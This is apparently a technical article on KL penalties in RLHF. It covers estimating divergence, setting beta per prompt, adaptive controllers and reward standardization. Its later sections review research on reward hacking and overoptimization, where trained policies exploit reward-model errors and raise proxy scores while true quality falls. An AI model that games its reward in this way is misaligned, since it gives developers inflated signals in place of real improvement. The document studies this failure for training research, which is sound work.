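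*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training gives the usual code for estimating the KL divergence, which sums the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and subtracts one sum from the other. The sum matters, rather than the per-token average, because the prediction is for a whole response. An average of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 200 tokens.

This measurement also has sampling error. At the optimum, the log-ratio is r/β minus a constant, so for Gaussian rewards its standard deviation is σ_ref/β. With m responses, the standard error of the measured divergence is √(2·KL/m). For a true divergence of 2 nats and 64 responses, the standard error is 0.25 nats.

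If prediction and measurement differ by more than these errors, a plot of log-ratio against reward for one prompt can help find the cause. For the tilted policy, this plot is a straight line with slope 1/β, whatever the distribution of rewards. With standardized reward on the horizontal axis, the slope is σ_ref/β, the inverse of the effective coefficient.

- **The slope is below 1/β.** Training probably stopped early. If the prediction was 8 nats on a prompt with Gaussian rewards and a spread of 2, and the measured value is 2 nats, the policy has reached the point where a coefficient of 1 would have put it, although β was 0.5.
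- **The points scatter widely around the line.** Something other than this prompt's reward has changed the policy. Training on other prompts can do this through shared parameters, and so can a habit such as writing longer answers. Matrenok and colleagues looked for that habit by comparing β times the log-ratio with response length.
- **The slope is right but the divergence is not.** The policy has reached its target, and the Gaussian formula was wrong for this prompt. Pass/fail rewards and long upper tails are the likely reasons.
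- **The points follow a curve.** The algorithm may have a different optimum. GRPO's fixed point gives such a curve, because its factor is 1/(1 − t) instead of exp(t).

The slope is informative even when β is zero and the formula predicts no finite divergence. If the plot for a prompt is roughly straight, the inverse of its slope is the coefficient that would have led to the same policy. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

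### Choosing β for a target divergence

Suppose a developer wants a divergence of k nats on every prompt. Solving the Gaussian formula for β gives

β(x) = σ̂(x)/√(2k).

For a target KL divergence of 2 nats, β is half the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Errors in the estimated standard deviation, σ̂, change the divergence. With eight responses, an estimate 27% too low leads to 3.8 nats, and one 27% too high leads to 1.2 nats. These errors don't average out across prompts, because the divergence is proportional to 1/σ̂². For prompts with Gaussian rewards, the average divergence is (n−1)/(n−3) times the target, where n is the number of responses per prompt. The average is 40% too high with eight responses and 3% too high with 64.

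If rewards aren't Gaussian, the sampled rewards can replace the formula. Give each of the n responses the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The estimated divergence is then Σ_i w_i log(n·w_i). It never rises as β increases, so bisection can find the right β by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward first prevents overflow without changing the result, because constant offsets cancel.

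Suppose 10 of 100 reference responses to a prompt pass a test, and the target is 0.5 nats. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.3, so the Gaussian formula gives β = 0.3, but that coefficient would produce a divergence of 1.21 nats. Bisection gives β = 0.46. If 90 of the 100 responses pass, no coefficient reaches the target, because the divergence can't exceed 0.105 nats. A program that sets β for each prompt therefore needs a lower limit on β, or it will keep reducing the coefficient on easy prompts.

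### What samples cannot show

The estimate from n sampled responses can't exceed log n, which is 2.08 nats for eight responses and 4.16 for 64. It reaches this limit when β is so small that one response gets all the weight. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit is lower. The estimate becomes unreliable well before it reaches the limit, because a few high-reward responses get most of the weight.

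A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample share, (Σw_i)²/(n·Σw_i²). It is 1 when all weights are equal and 1/n when one response has all the weight. For Gaussian rewards and large n, it approaches exp(−σ_ref²/β²), which equals exp(−2·KL). The next table shows what a typical sample would give, using 64 rewards at evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution.

| σ_ref/β | True KL (nats) | Estimate from 64 rewards | Effective sample share | Responses needed to estimate Z within 10% |
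|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 37% | 170 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8% | 5,400 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.00001% | 890 million |

At a ratio of 2, the 64 responses are equivalent to about one independent draw from the tilted policy. Bisection would then choose too small a β, because the samples understate the divergence at every β. The Gaussian formula does not cap the divergence, but it assumes that rewards stay Gaussian far above the highest sampled reward.

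The last column comes from an error formula that Matrenok and colleagues derive for Gaussian rewards. When n is large enough, the standard error of the estimated log Z is

√( (exp(σ_ref²/β²) − 1)/n ).

The earlier figure of about 10⁴⁰ samples, for standard normal rewards and β = 0.1, is a rounding of e¹⁰⁰, which is closer to 3 × 10⁴³. With e¹⁰⁰ samples, the standard error of log Z would still be 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because its updates don't use Z. The noise affects methods that fit a policy to absolute rewards by regression, and any attempt to predict a strongly tilted policy from reference samples.

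Ziegler and colleagues ran into the same limit when they compared trained policies with the estimated optimum. The policies' rewards kept rising at larger KL divergences, where estimating the optimal reward would have taken too many samples.

### Why an adaptive controller doesn't equalize prompts

An alternative to predicting the divergence is to measure it during training and adjust β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments. At each update t, their controller computes the relative error

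e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and then sets

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t).

β rises when the divergence is too high and falls when it is too low. Clipping the error limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

KL_t is the average divergence over prompts, and the controller stops adjusting β once that average is on target. If the three Gaussian prompts, with reward spreads of 0.5, 1 and 2, appear in equal numbers and the target is 2 nats, the controller settles at β = 0.66, provided training keeps up with the changes in β.

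| Reward spread | KL with the controller (nats) | Coefficient needed for 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1 |
| Average | 2.00 | |

The average divergence equals the target, though no individual prompt's divergence does. Changing β multiplies all three divergences by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1 to 4 to 16 whatever the target. Each prompt's divergence also depends on the other prompts in the mix. If half the prompts had a spread of 2 and a quarter had each of the other two spreads, β would settle at 0.76 and the divergence on the prompts with the smallest spread would fall from 0.29 to 0.22 nats.

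More elaborate controllers are also limited to one β for all prompts. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, adjusts β with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated past values and its latest change. The controller keeps the average divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20 nats, and the paper reports that it settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule.

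Running Ziegler's controller separately for each prompt wouldn't help much. A prompt that appears three times in training would get only three updates, which could change its coefficient by about 6% at most. A controller works better if each prompt's rewards are first divided by σ̂, which corrects for differences in spread between prompts and leaves the controller to set the overall coefficient. In the example, that coefficient would settle at 0.5, and with accurate estimates of the spread, all three prompts would have a divergence of 2 nats.

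### What training libraries use now

Lambert reports that most developers have gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the KL penalty. Hugging Face's TRL library removed its adaptive controller after version 0.11.4, and open-instruct, another training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05. Lambert also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as recent model families whose training recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert co-wrote a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version of that recipe used β = 0.

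The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* now gives a default β of zero, whereas Vojnovic and Yun cited a default of 0.04 in 2025. The trainer can divide rewards by the standard deviation of each prompt's group or of the whole batch, or leave them unscaled. The batch option uses the same divisor for all prompts at each step, so it preserves differences in reward scale between prompts.

Other libraries still offer adaptive controllers. In the training library verl, an adaptive coefficient is optional; the sample settings in its *Config Explanation* use a fixed one and leave the KL penalty on rewards off by default. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* follows Ziegler and colleagues and takes one starting coefficient and one target. OpenDILab's *kl controller* also stores a single coefficient, but it replaces the constant 0.1 with the number of steps since the last update divided by a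 "horizon", so a longer horizon makes β change more slowly. All of these rules multiply the old β by a factor, so a β that starts at zero stays at zero.

The standard logs can also hide differences between prompts. Hugging Face's trainer records the average KL divergence (only if β isn't zero), the standard deviation of reward over the whole batch, and the share of samples whose group has no reward spread. None of these gives the reward spread or the divergence for a particular prompt. But the trainer already scores a group of responses to each prompt, so developers could save σ̂ for each group with almost no overhead. Only the earliest of these values would estimate σ_ref(x).

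### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave rewards raw | Nothing | Label noise and quirks of the reward model change the strength of the penalty |
| Divide by σ̂, with a floor | σ̂ for each prompt and an estimate of scoring noise | Removes real differences in importance |
| Shrink σ̂ towards a pooled value | σ̂ for each prompt and its variation across prompts | Corrects unusual prompts only partly |
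| Clip rewards | A maximum distance from the prompt's average | Top responses tie, and narrow spreads stay narrow |
| Use ranks | Many reference responses per prompt | Discards the size of reward gaps |
| Set β for each prompt | σ̂ or the sampled rewards | Sampling error, and targets that no β can reach |
| Set β for each domain | Domain labels and a few responses per prompt | Leaves differences within a domain |

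**Floors.** A floor replaces the divisor σ̂ with a minimum value σ_min whenever σ̂ is smaller. With a floor of 0.1, the two answers scored 0.01 apart in the earlier example end up 0.1 apart instead of 2. A constant that only prevents division by zero is far too small to do this. A sensible floor is the size of the reward model's noise, which developers could estimate by scoring rewordings that don't change an answer's quality. Below the floor, the divergence again depends on the spread. For Gaussian rewards, a prompt with a spread of 0.02 and a floor of 0.1 would have 4% of the divergence of prompts above the floor. If the spread is narrow because the labels are inconsistent, and the choice between answers matters, the floor leaves the policy too close to the reference.

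**Shrinkage.** Shrinking moves each estimate towards a typical value for all prompts, σ_pool, and moves noisy estimates further. One version uses the divisor

σ̂^w · σ_pool^(1−w).

The weight w is the share of the variance of log σ̂ that comes from true differences between prompts. For Gaussian rewards, sampling error alone contributes a variance of about 0.083 with eight responses and 0.008 with 64. If true differences contribute 0.25, w is 0.75 with eight responses and 0.97 with 64. With eight responses and σ_pool = 1, a prompt with σ̂ = 0.25 then has a divisor of 0.35, so its rewards are multiplied by 2.8 instead of 4. Hugging Face's batch option resembles setting w = 0.

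Developers can also lower w deliberately to keep some of the original differences between prompts. With Gaussian rewards and accurate estimates, the divergence is proportional to σ_ref^(2(1−w)). At w = 0.5, the prompt with the largest σ_ref of the three has four times the divergence of the prompt with the smallest. The ratio is 16 with raw rewards and 1 at w = 1.

**Clipping.** If clipping limits a prompt's rewards to a range of width R, their variance can't exceed R²/4 under any policy. Using this limit in the earlier derivative of the divergence, λK″(λ), gives

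KL ≤ R²/(8β²).

With β = 0.5 and rewards clipped to within 1 of the prompt's average, the divergence of the tilted policy is at most 2 nats, even if the unclipped rewards have a long tail. The limits should be relative to the prompt's own average, because a fixed range would make the result depend on arbitrary offsets. Clipping prevents very large divergences but doesn't help prompts whose rewards are too close together. It also removes any reward difference between responses above the upper limit.

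Setting a separate coefficient β(x) for each prompt, in proportion to σ̂(x), gives the same ideal policy as dividing the rewards by σ̂(x), but the two methods weight prompts differently when the prompts share parameters. MallowsPO and ε-DPO already vary the coefficient between pairs in DPO, though neither aims for a chosen divergence on each prompt.

A coefficient is much easier to estimate for a whole domain, such as mathematics or casual conversation, than for a single prompt. If 100 prompts in a domain share the same true spread, eight responses to each are enough to estimate it within about 3%. Developers can also measure the divergence for each domain during training and run a separate controller on each. Because a domain appears in nearly every batch, its controller gets far more updates than one for a single prompt would.

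## Should every prompt be held equally close to the reference policy?

Dividing rewards by σ̂, ranking them, and setting β separately for each prompt all make the policy's divergence from the reference more similar across prompts. With raw rewards and a single β, the policy moves further from the reference on prompts with wider reward spreads. Whether similar or varying divergence is better depends on how much improvement a unit of reward represents on each prompt, and on how far developers can trust the reward model on that prompt.

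### One price for every prompt

The case for a single β starts from one limit shared by all prompts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) maximize average reward while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, within a limit K. The policy can therefore move further from the reference policy on some prompts than on others. A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a penalty, and a single limit needs only one multiplier. Lee and colleagues describe β in RLHF as a multiplier of this kind.

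If one more nat of KL would add 0.8 to the reward on one prompt and 0.2 on another, moving some KL from the second prompt to the first raises the average reward. Such moves stop helping only when one more nat would add the same reward, β, on every prompt.

For Gaussian rewards, the tilted policy at a divergence of k nats has a mean reward σ_ref·√(2k) above the reference's, and this gain grows at a rate of σ_ref/√(2k) per nat. Setting this rate equal to β gives the earlier formula, k = σ_ref²/(2β²). The table compares β = 0.5 on the three Gaussian prompts with a rule that gives each prompt the same 3.5 nats.

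| Reward spread | KL, single β | Gain in reward | Gain in standard deviations | KL, equal | Gain in reward | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.32 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 5.29 | 2.65 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 3.09 | 2.65 |

A single β gives the largest possible gain when gains are measured in reward, and equal divergence does when they are measured in standard deviations, so comparing the two can't establish which unit is right.

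Choosing the wrong unit loses 12% of the attainable gain, whichever unit is the wrong one. The fraction of the gain kept is the mean of the reward spreads divided by their root mean square. If half the prompts had a spread of 1 and half a spread of 2, the loss would be 5%. With spreads of 0.1, 1 and 10 in equal numbers, it would be 36%. A developer whose prompts have similar reward spreads can largely ignore the choice.

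Divergence should be weighed against true utility. If reward is utility multiplied by a(x) plus an offset, the best divergence on each prompt is proportional to the square of the utility's spread. A single β achieves this when a(x) is constant across prompts, while equal divergence achieves it when only a(x) varies. If both factors contribute equally, so that each is the square root of the reward spread, the best rule is halfway between these two, and shrinkage with w = 0.5 reproduces it exactly. Label noise makes a constant a(x) unlikely for a learned reward, but it doesn't make the spread of utility equal across prompts.

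For tasks with checkable answers, *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) favours hard prompts instead. Each prompt has a fixed reward budget, and the policy sharpens in proportion to 1/(kβ), where k is smaller on harder prompts. If k correct responses split a budget of 1, for example, each earns 1/k, and the effective coefficient is kβ by the scale identity. The coefficient is then eight times as high when all eight responses in a group are correct as when only one is. The paper argues that a model has little left to learn on easy prompts, and that sharpening further on them encourages it to overfit to templates that are easy to repeat.

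### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* offers another reason to keep the raw scale. It treats the reference policy as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. The reward gap between two responses, divided by β, is then a log-likelihood ratio, which is how much the evidence shifts their log-odds. A larger reward scale means stronger evidence, which should move the policy further. On this view, standardizing rewards discards information about the strength of that evidence.

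A single preference label can supply evidence of this kind. Suppose a labeler picks the better response 88% of the time and prefers B. By Bayes' rule, this label raises the odds that B is better by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. The Bradley–Terry reward gap at 88% agreement is the logarithm of this factor, so at β = 1 the tilted policy shifts its odds by as much as one such label justifies. At β = 0.1, it shifts them by a factor of about 450 million, as if ten independent labelers had all picked B. For labelers who are right 62% of the time, the factors are 1.6 at β = 1 and 134 at β = 0.1.

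But the reward gap does not grow as labels accumulate. Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses and 620 choose B. If each person is independently right 62% of the time, the combined evidence for B is about 117 nats, which makes it practically certain that B is better. The fitted reward gap is still 0.5, while an unregularized fit to a single label can produce a much larger one. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one response, not how strong the combined evidence is that it is better.

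Staying close to the reference policy matters more on prompts where people want different things, because it keeps more than one answer available. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* reports that labelers agreed only 68% of the time in one earlier RLHF project and 72% in another, and argues that such diversity makes a single ground truth problematic. If 62% of people want B and 38% want A, a policy that starts from even odds returns B 62% of the time at β = 1, which matches the split.

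This argument for caution depends on β and on the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the same policy returns B 99.3% of the time, so the minority's answer almost disappears. If the reference returned B only 5% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 would return it 8% of the time, even though most people want it. If people disagree because the answer is hard to check, a policy that stays close to the reference keeps the reference's mistakes.

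The Bayesian reading also doesn't determine which function of the reward should count as evidence. The same paper calls exponentiating the reward the standard choice but not the only one. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid transformation, use the probability that a response beats a good reference response. They reject the raw scale because Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities". Both choices lead to valid posteriors, but they differ in how much weight they give to an increase in win probability from 99% to 99.9%.

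*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives reason to doubt that the Bayesian result applies when developers limit divergence by stopping training early instead of using a KL penalty. Early stopping limits how far the policy moves but doesn't make it converge to the posterior. The argument from evidence is therefore weaker for the many recent training runs without a KL term.

### Equal treatment

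If success means beating the reference policy's response on each prompt, as it does for Balashankar and colleagues, reward scale doesn't matter because it never affects which response wins. A user whose prompt has a narrow reward spread doesn't benefit from a large gain on another user's prompt.

On the three Gaussian prompts, a single β of 0.5 gives win rates of 76%, 92% and 99.8%, from the narrowest reward spread to the widest. With a KL of 3.5 nats on each prompt, all three win rates are 97%. The single β uses 4.5 more nats on the widest prompt, which raises its win rate by less than 3 percentage points, while the narrowest prompt stays at 76%. Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, this measure favours dividing the KL more evenly across prompts.

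Balashankar and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty lets a model learn a new task while keeping its existing skills, and they prove a version of this for log-linear models. If the penalty is a proxy for lost skills, a prompt's reward scale gives no reason to think that a nat of divergence on that prompt loses more skill than a nat on another. The only dispute is then how to measure the benefit of diverging.

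Treating prompts equally can't mean reaching the same raw reward on all of them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that a single reward target encourages reward hacking on prompts where that target is unattainable.

The main objection to equal divergence is that it moves the policy even where all responses are equally good. Suppose the reward model is accurate on half the prompts, where the reward spread is 1. On the other half, the responses are equally good, and noise alone gives the scores a spread of 0.1. With an average KL budget of 0.5 nats per prompt, equal divergence uses half the nats on the noisy prompts and raises average utility by 0.50. A single β puts 99% of the nats on the first half, so average utility rises by 0.70.

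The waste looks smaller when measured by win rate. People would prefer the trained policy's response 63% of the time under equal divergence and 67% under a single β, counting ties as half. With a budget of 3.5 nats, the gap narrows to 73% against 75%, because the win rate on the useful prompts is already close to its limit. These figures assume that movement on the noisy prompts is harmless, which is not true if, for example, the errors favour longer answers.

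### Where the reward model is wrong

A wide reward spread can also come from errors. Suppose the reward on a prompt is utility plus an independent error, both Gaussian, with standard deviations s_u and s_e. Under the tilted policy, mean reward rises by its variance divided by β, which is (s_u² + s_e²)/β, but mean utility rises by only s_u²/β.

Suppose two prompts each have a reward standard deviation of 2, with β = 0.5. On the first, reward equals utility. On the second, utility has a standard deviation of 1 and the rest of the variation in reward is error. The policy moves 8 nats on each prompt, and reward rises by 8 on both, but utility rises by 8 on the first and only 2 on the second. A further step would add 0.5 of utility per nat on the first prompt and 0.125 on the second. These marginal gains would be equal if the policy had moved only 0.5 nats on the second prompt.

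Neither a single β nor standardization corrects this, because both prompts have the same reward spread. Training on the expected utility given the score does. Here, that means multiplying each reward's distance from the prompt's average by s_u²/(s_u² + s_e²), which is 1/4 on the second prompt. A single β then gives the right divergence on both prompts. The argument for a single β can therefore still hold when the reward model makes errors of this kind, but only if developers know how reliable the model is on each prompt.

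The spread of rewards doesn't indicate how reliable they are. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a perfectly accurate reward model had a much narrower spread than less accurate ones.

#### When more optimization makes things worse

With independent Gaussian errors, utility rises slowly but never falls. In practice it can fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. In Aouad and colleagues' summary of the result, gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later declines.

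Recent systems show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a common gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper doesn't claim that human-judged quality declined.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization grows stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-N sampling and tilted policies. If prompts follow different patterns, average true reward can rise while true reward on some prompts is already falling.

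They illustrated the second pattern with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, which kept the reward scores comparable. In the top few percent of scores, they made true reward fall as the proxy reward rose. As N grew, best-of-N sampling first increased true reward and then reduced it. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a tuned, softer form of best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than the ordinary form once N reached about 50.

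Equal divergence offers limited protection against this failure. Suppose the reward model is unreliable in the top 5% of the reference policy's responses on every prompt. With a single β of 0.5, the trained policy draws 26%, 64% and 99% of its responses to the three Gaussian prompts from that region. With 3.5 nats on each prompt, the share is 84% on all three. Equalizing the divergence lowers the share on the widest prompt but raises the average from 63% to 84%. Keeping most responses to every prompt out of the region would require a common limit much lower than 3.5 nats.

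#### Evidence from individual prompts

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, come closest to measuring overoptimization prompt by prompt. They had a language model write 30 candidates for each of many personalized writing tasks, and used reward models to choose among them. As a stand-in for true quality, they used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user wrote. On scholarly titles, the scores of a reward model shared by all users correlated negatively with ROUGE on 46% of the prompts, compared with 37% for reward models trained separately for each user.

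By their approximation, the gain from choosing the best of N candidates is proportional to the correlation times the standard deviation of true quality. If the correlation is negative, choosing by reward does more damage on prompts where quality varies more. But an uninformative reward model would also show a negative correlation on about half the prompts by chance. The shared model did no better than random selection at choosing titles, so the 46% may reflect a lack of information more than a systematic preference for bad titles. Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality, and best-of-N sampling doesn't train the policy.

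High reward scores can be a sign of reward hacking. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) investigated why adding new prompts had failed to improve training. About 90% of those prompts had reward scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and manual inspection showed that many of the high-scoring responses were reward hacking. The researchers then normalized scores within each domain and selected prompts with lower scores, which they considered less susceptible to hacking. Their result is about the level of reward, so it doesn't show that prompts with a wide spread of rewards are more prone to reward hacking.

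#### Distance or accuracy

A KL divergence that is safe in one setting can be harmful in another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes without a penalty tied to the reference policy. The 1B and 6.9B models drifted steadily from the reference without collapsing right away, but the 2.8B model was severely overoptimized at similar divergences.

A policy can also move far from the reference and still perform well if the reward model doesn't overestimate unfamiliar responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained without a KL penalty on an ordinary reward model moved far from the reference and performed poorly. After the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to avoid such overestimates, the policy again moved far but performed well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-N sampling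 by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each response's score. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, but with the uncertainty penalty it kept rising.

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the response greatly changes the score, and that penalizing large gradients steers training away from them. This penalty outperformed the KL penalty in their experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it doesn't rule out training that ends in a flat region where the reward is wrong.

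These results suggest that the allowed divergence should depend on how accurate the reward model is, which reward spread doesn't measure. The amount of preference data is one possible guide. In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain can't exceed

σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, a larger divergence can't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, and an illustrative p of 0.001, that point is 6.4 nats. On the Gaussian prompt with a spread of 2, a single β of 0.5 allows 8 nats and promises a gain of 8, of which at most 7.2 could be real.

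The threshold doesn't depend on σ, so prompts that the data cover equally well would have the same threshold, even if their reward spreads differ. A hundred times as much relevant data would raise it by about 4.6 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, this predicted growth with data fitted the results well, with R² between 97% and 99%. But the theory uses the same p and σ for all prompts, and applying it to differences between prompts goes beyond what the experiments tested.

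### Tests that would separate these positions

Researchers could test whether a unit of reward is worth the same on different prompts by showing people two prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and asking which prompt should get its better response. If people usually choose the prompt with the larger raw reward gap, even when its standardized gap is smaller, a single β is justified. If the standardized gaps predict their choices better, the raw scale is misleading.

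Researchers could check contested prompts by collecting new labels from people with more time or expertise. If agreement rises sharply, the narrow reward spread came from labelling errors, and the extra caution on those prompts was a mistake. If agreement stays the same, people probably want different answers, and the case for caution is stronger.

Data for a test of reward-model error already exist. Khalaf and colleagues used a public dataset with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by a gold reward model, and trained small proxy models on preferences derived from those scores. For each prompt, researchers could measure the spread of proxy rewards and find the tilt at which gold reward peaks. If the peak comes at about the same β on every prompt, the raw reward scale is a good guide to how far the policy can safely move. If it comes at about the same KL divergence, a common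 KL limit is better. If the peak's location is unrelated to the reward spread, developers need a separate estimate of reliability. For Gaussian rewards at a KL divergence of 3 nats, 12,600 responses are equivalent to only about 30 independent draws from the tilted policy, so peaks at larger divergences would be hard to locate.

A training experiment could compare raw rewards, rewards divided by each prompt's σ̂, and rewards divided by σ̂ values shuffled among the prompts, all at the same average KL divergence. The shuffled run would show whether any benefit of standardization comes from dividing each prompt's rewards by its own σ̂. Human raters should judge the results, with ties allowed, and the researchers should report the results separately for prompts with narrow and wide reward spreads.
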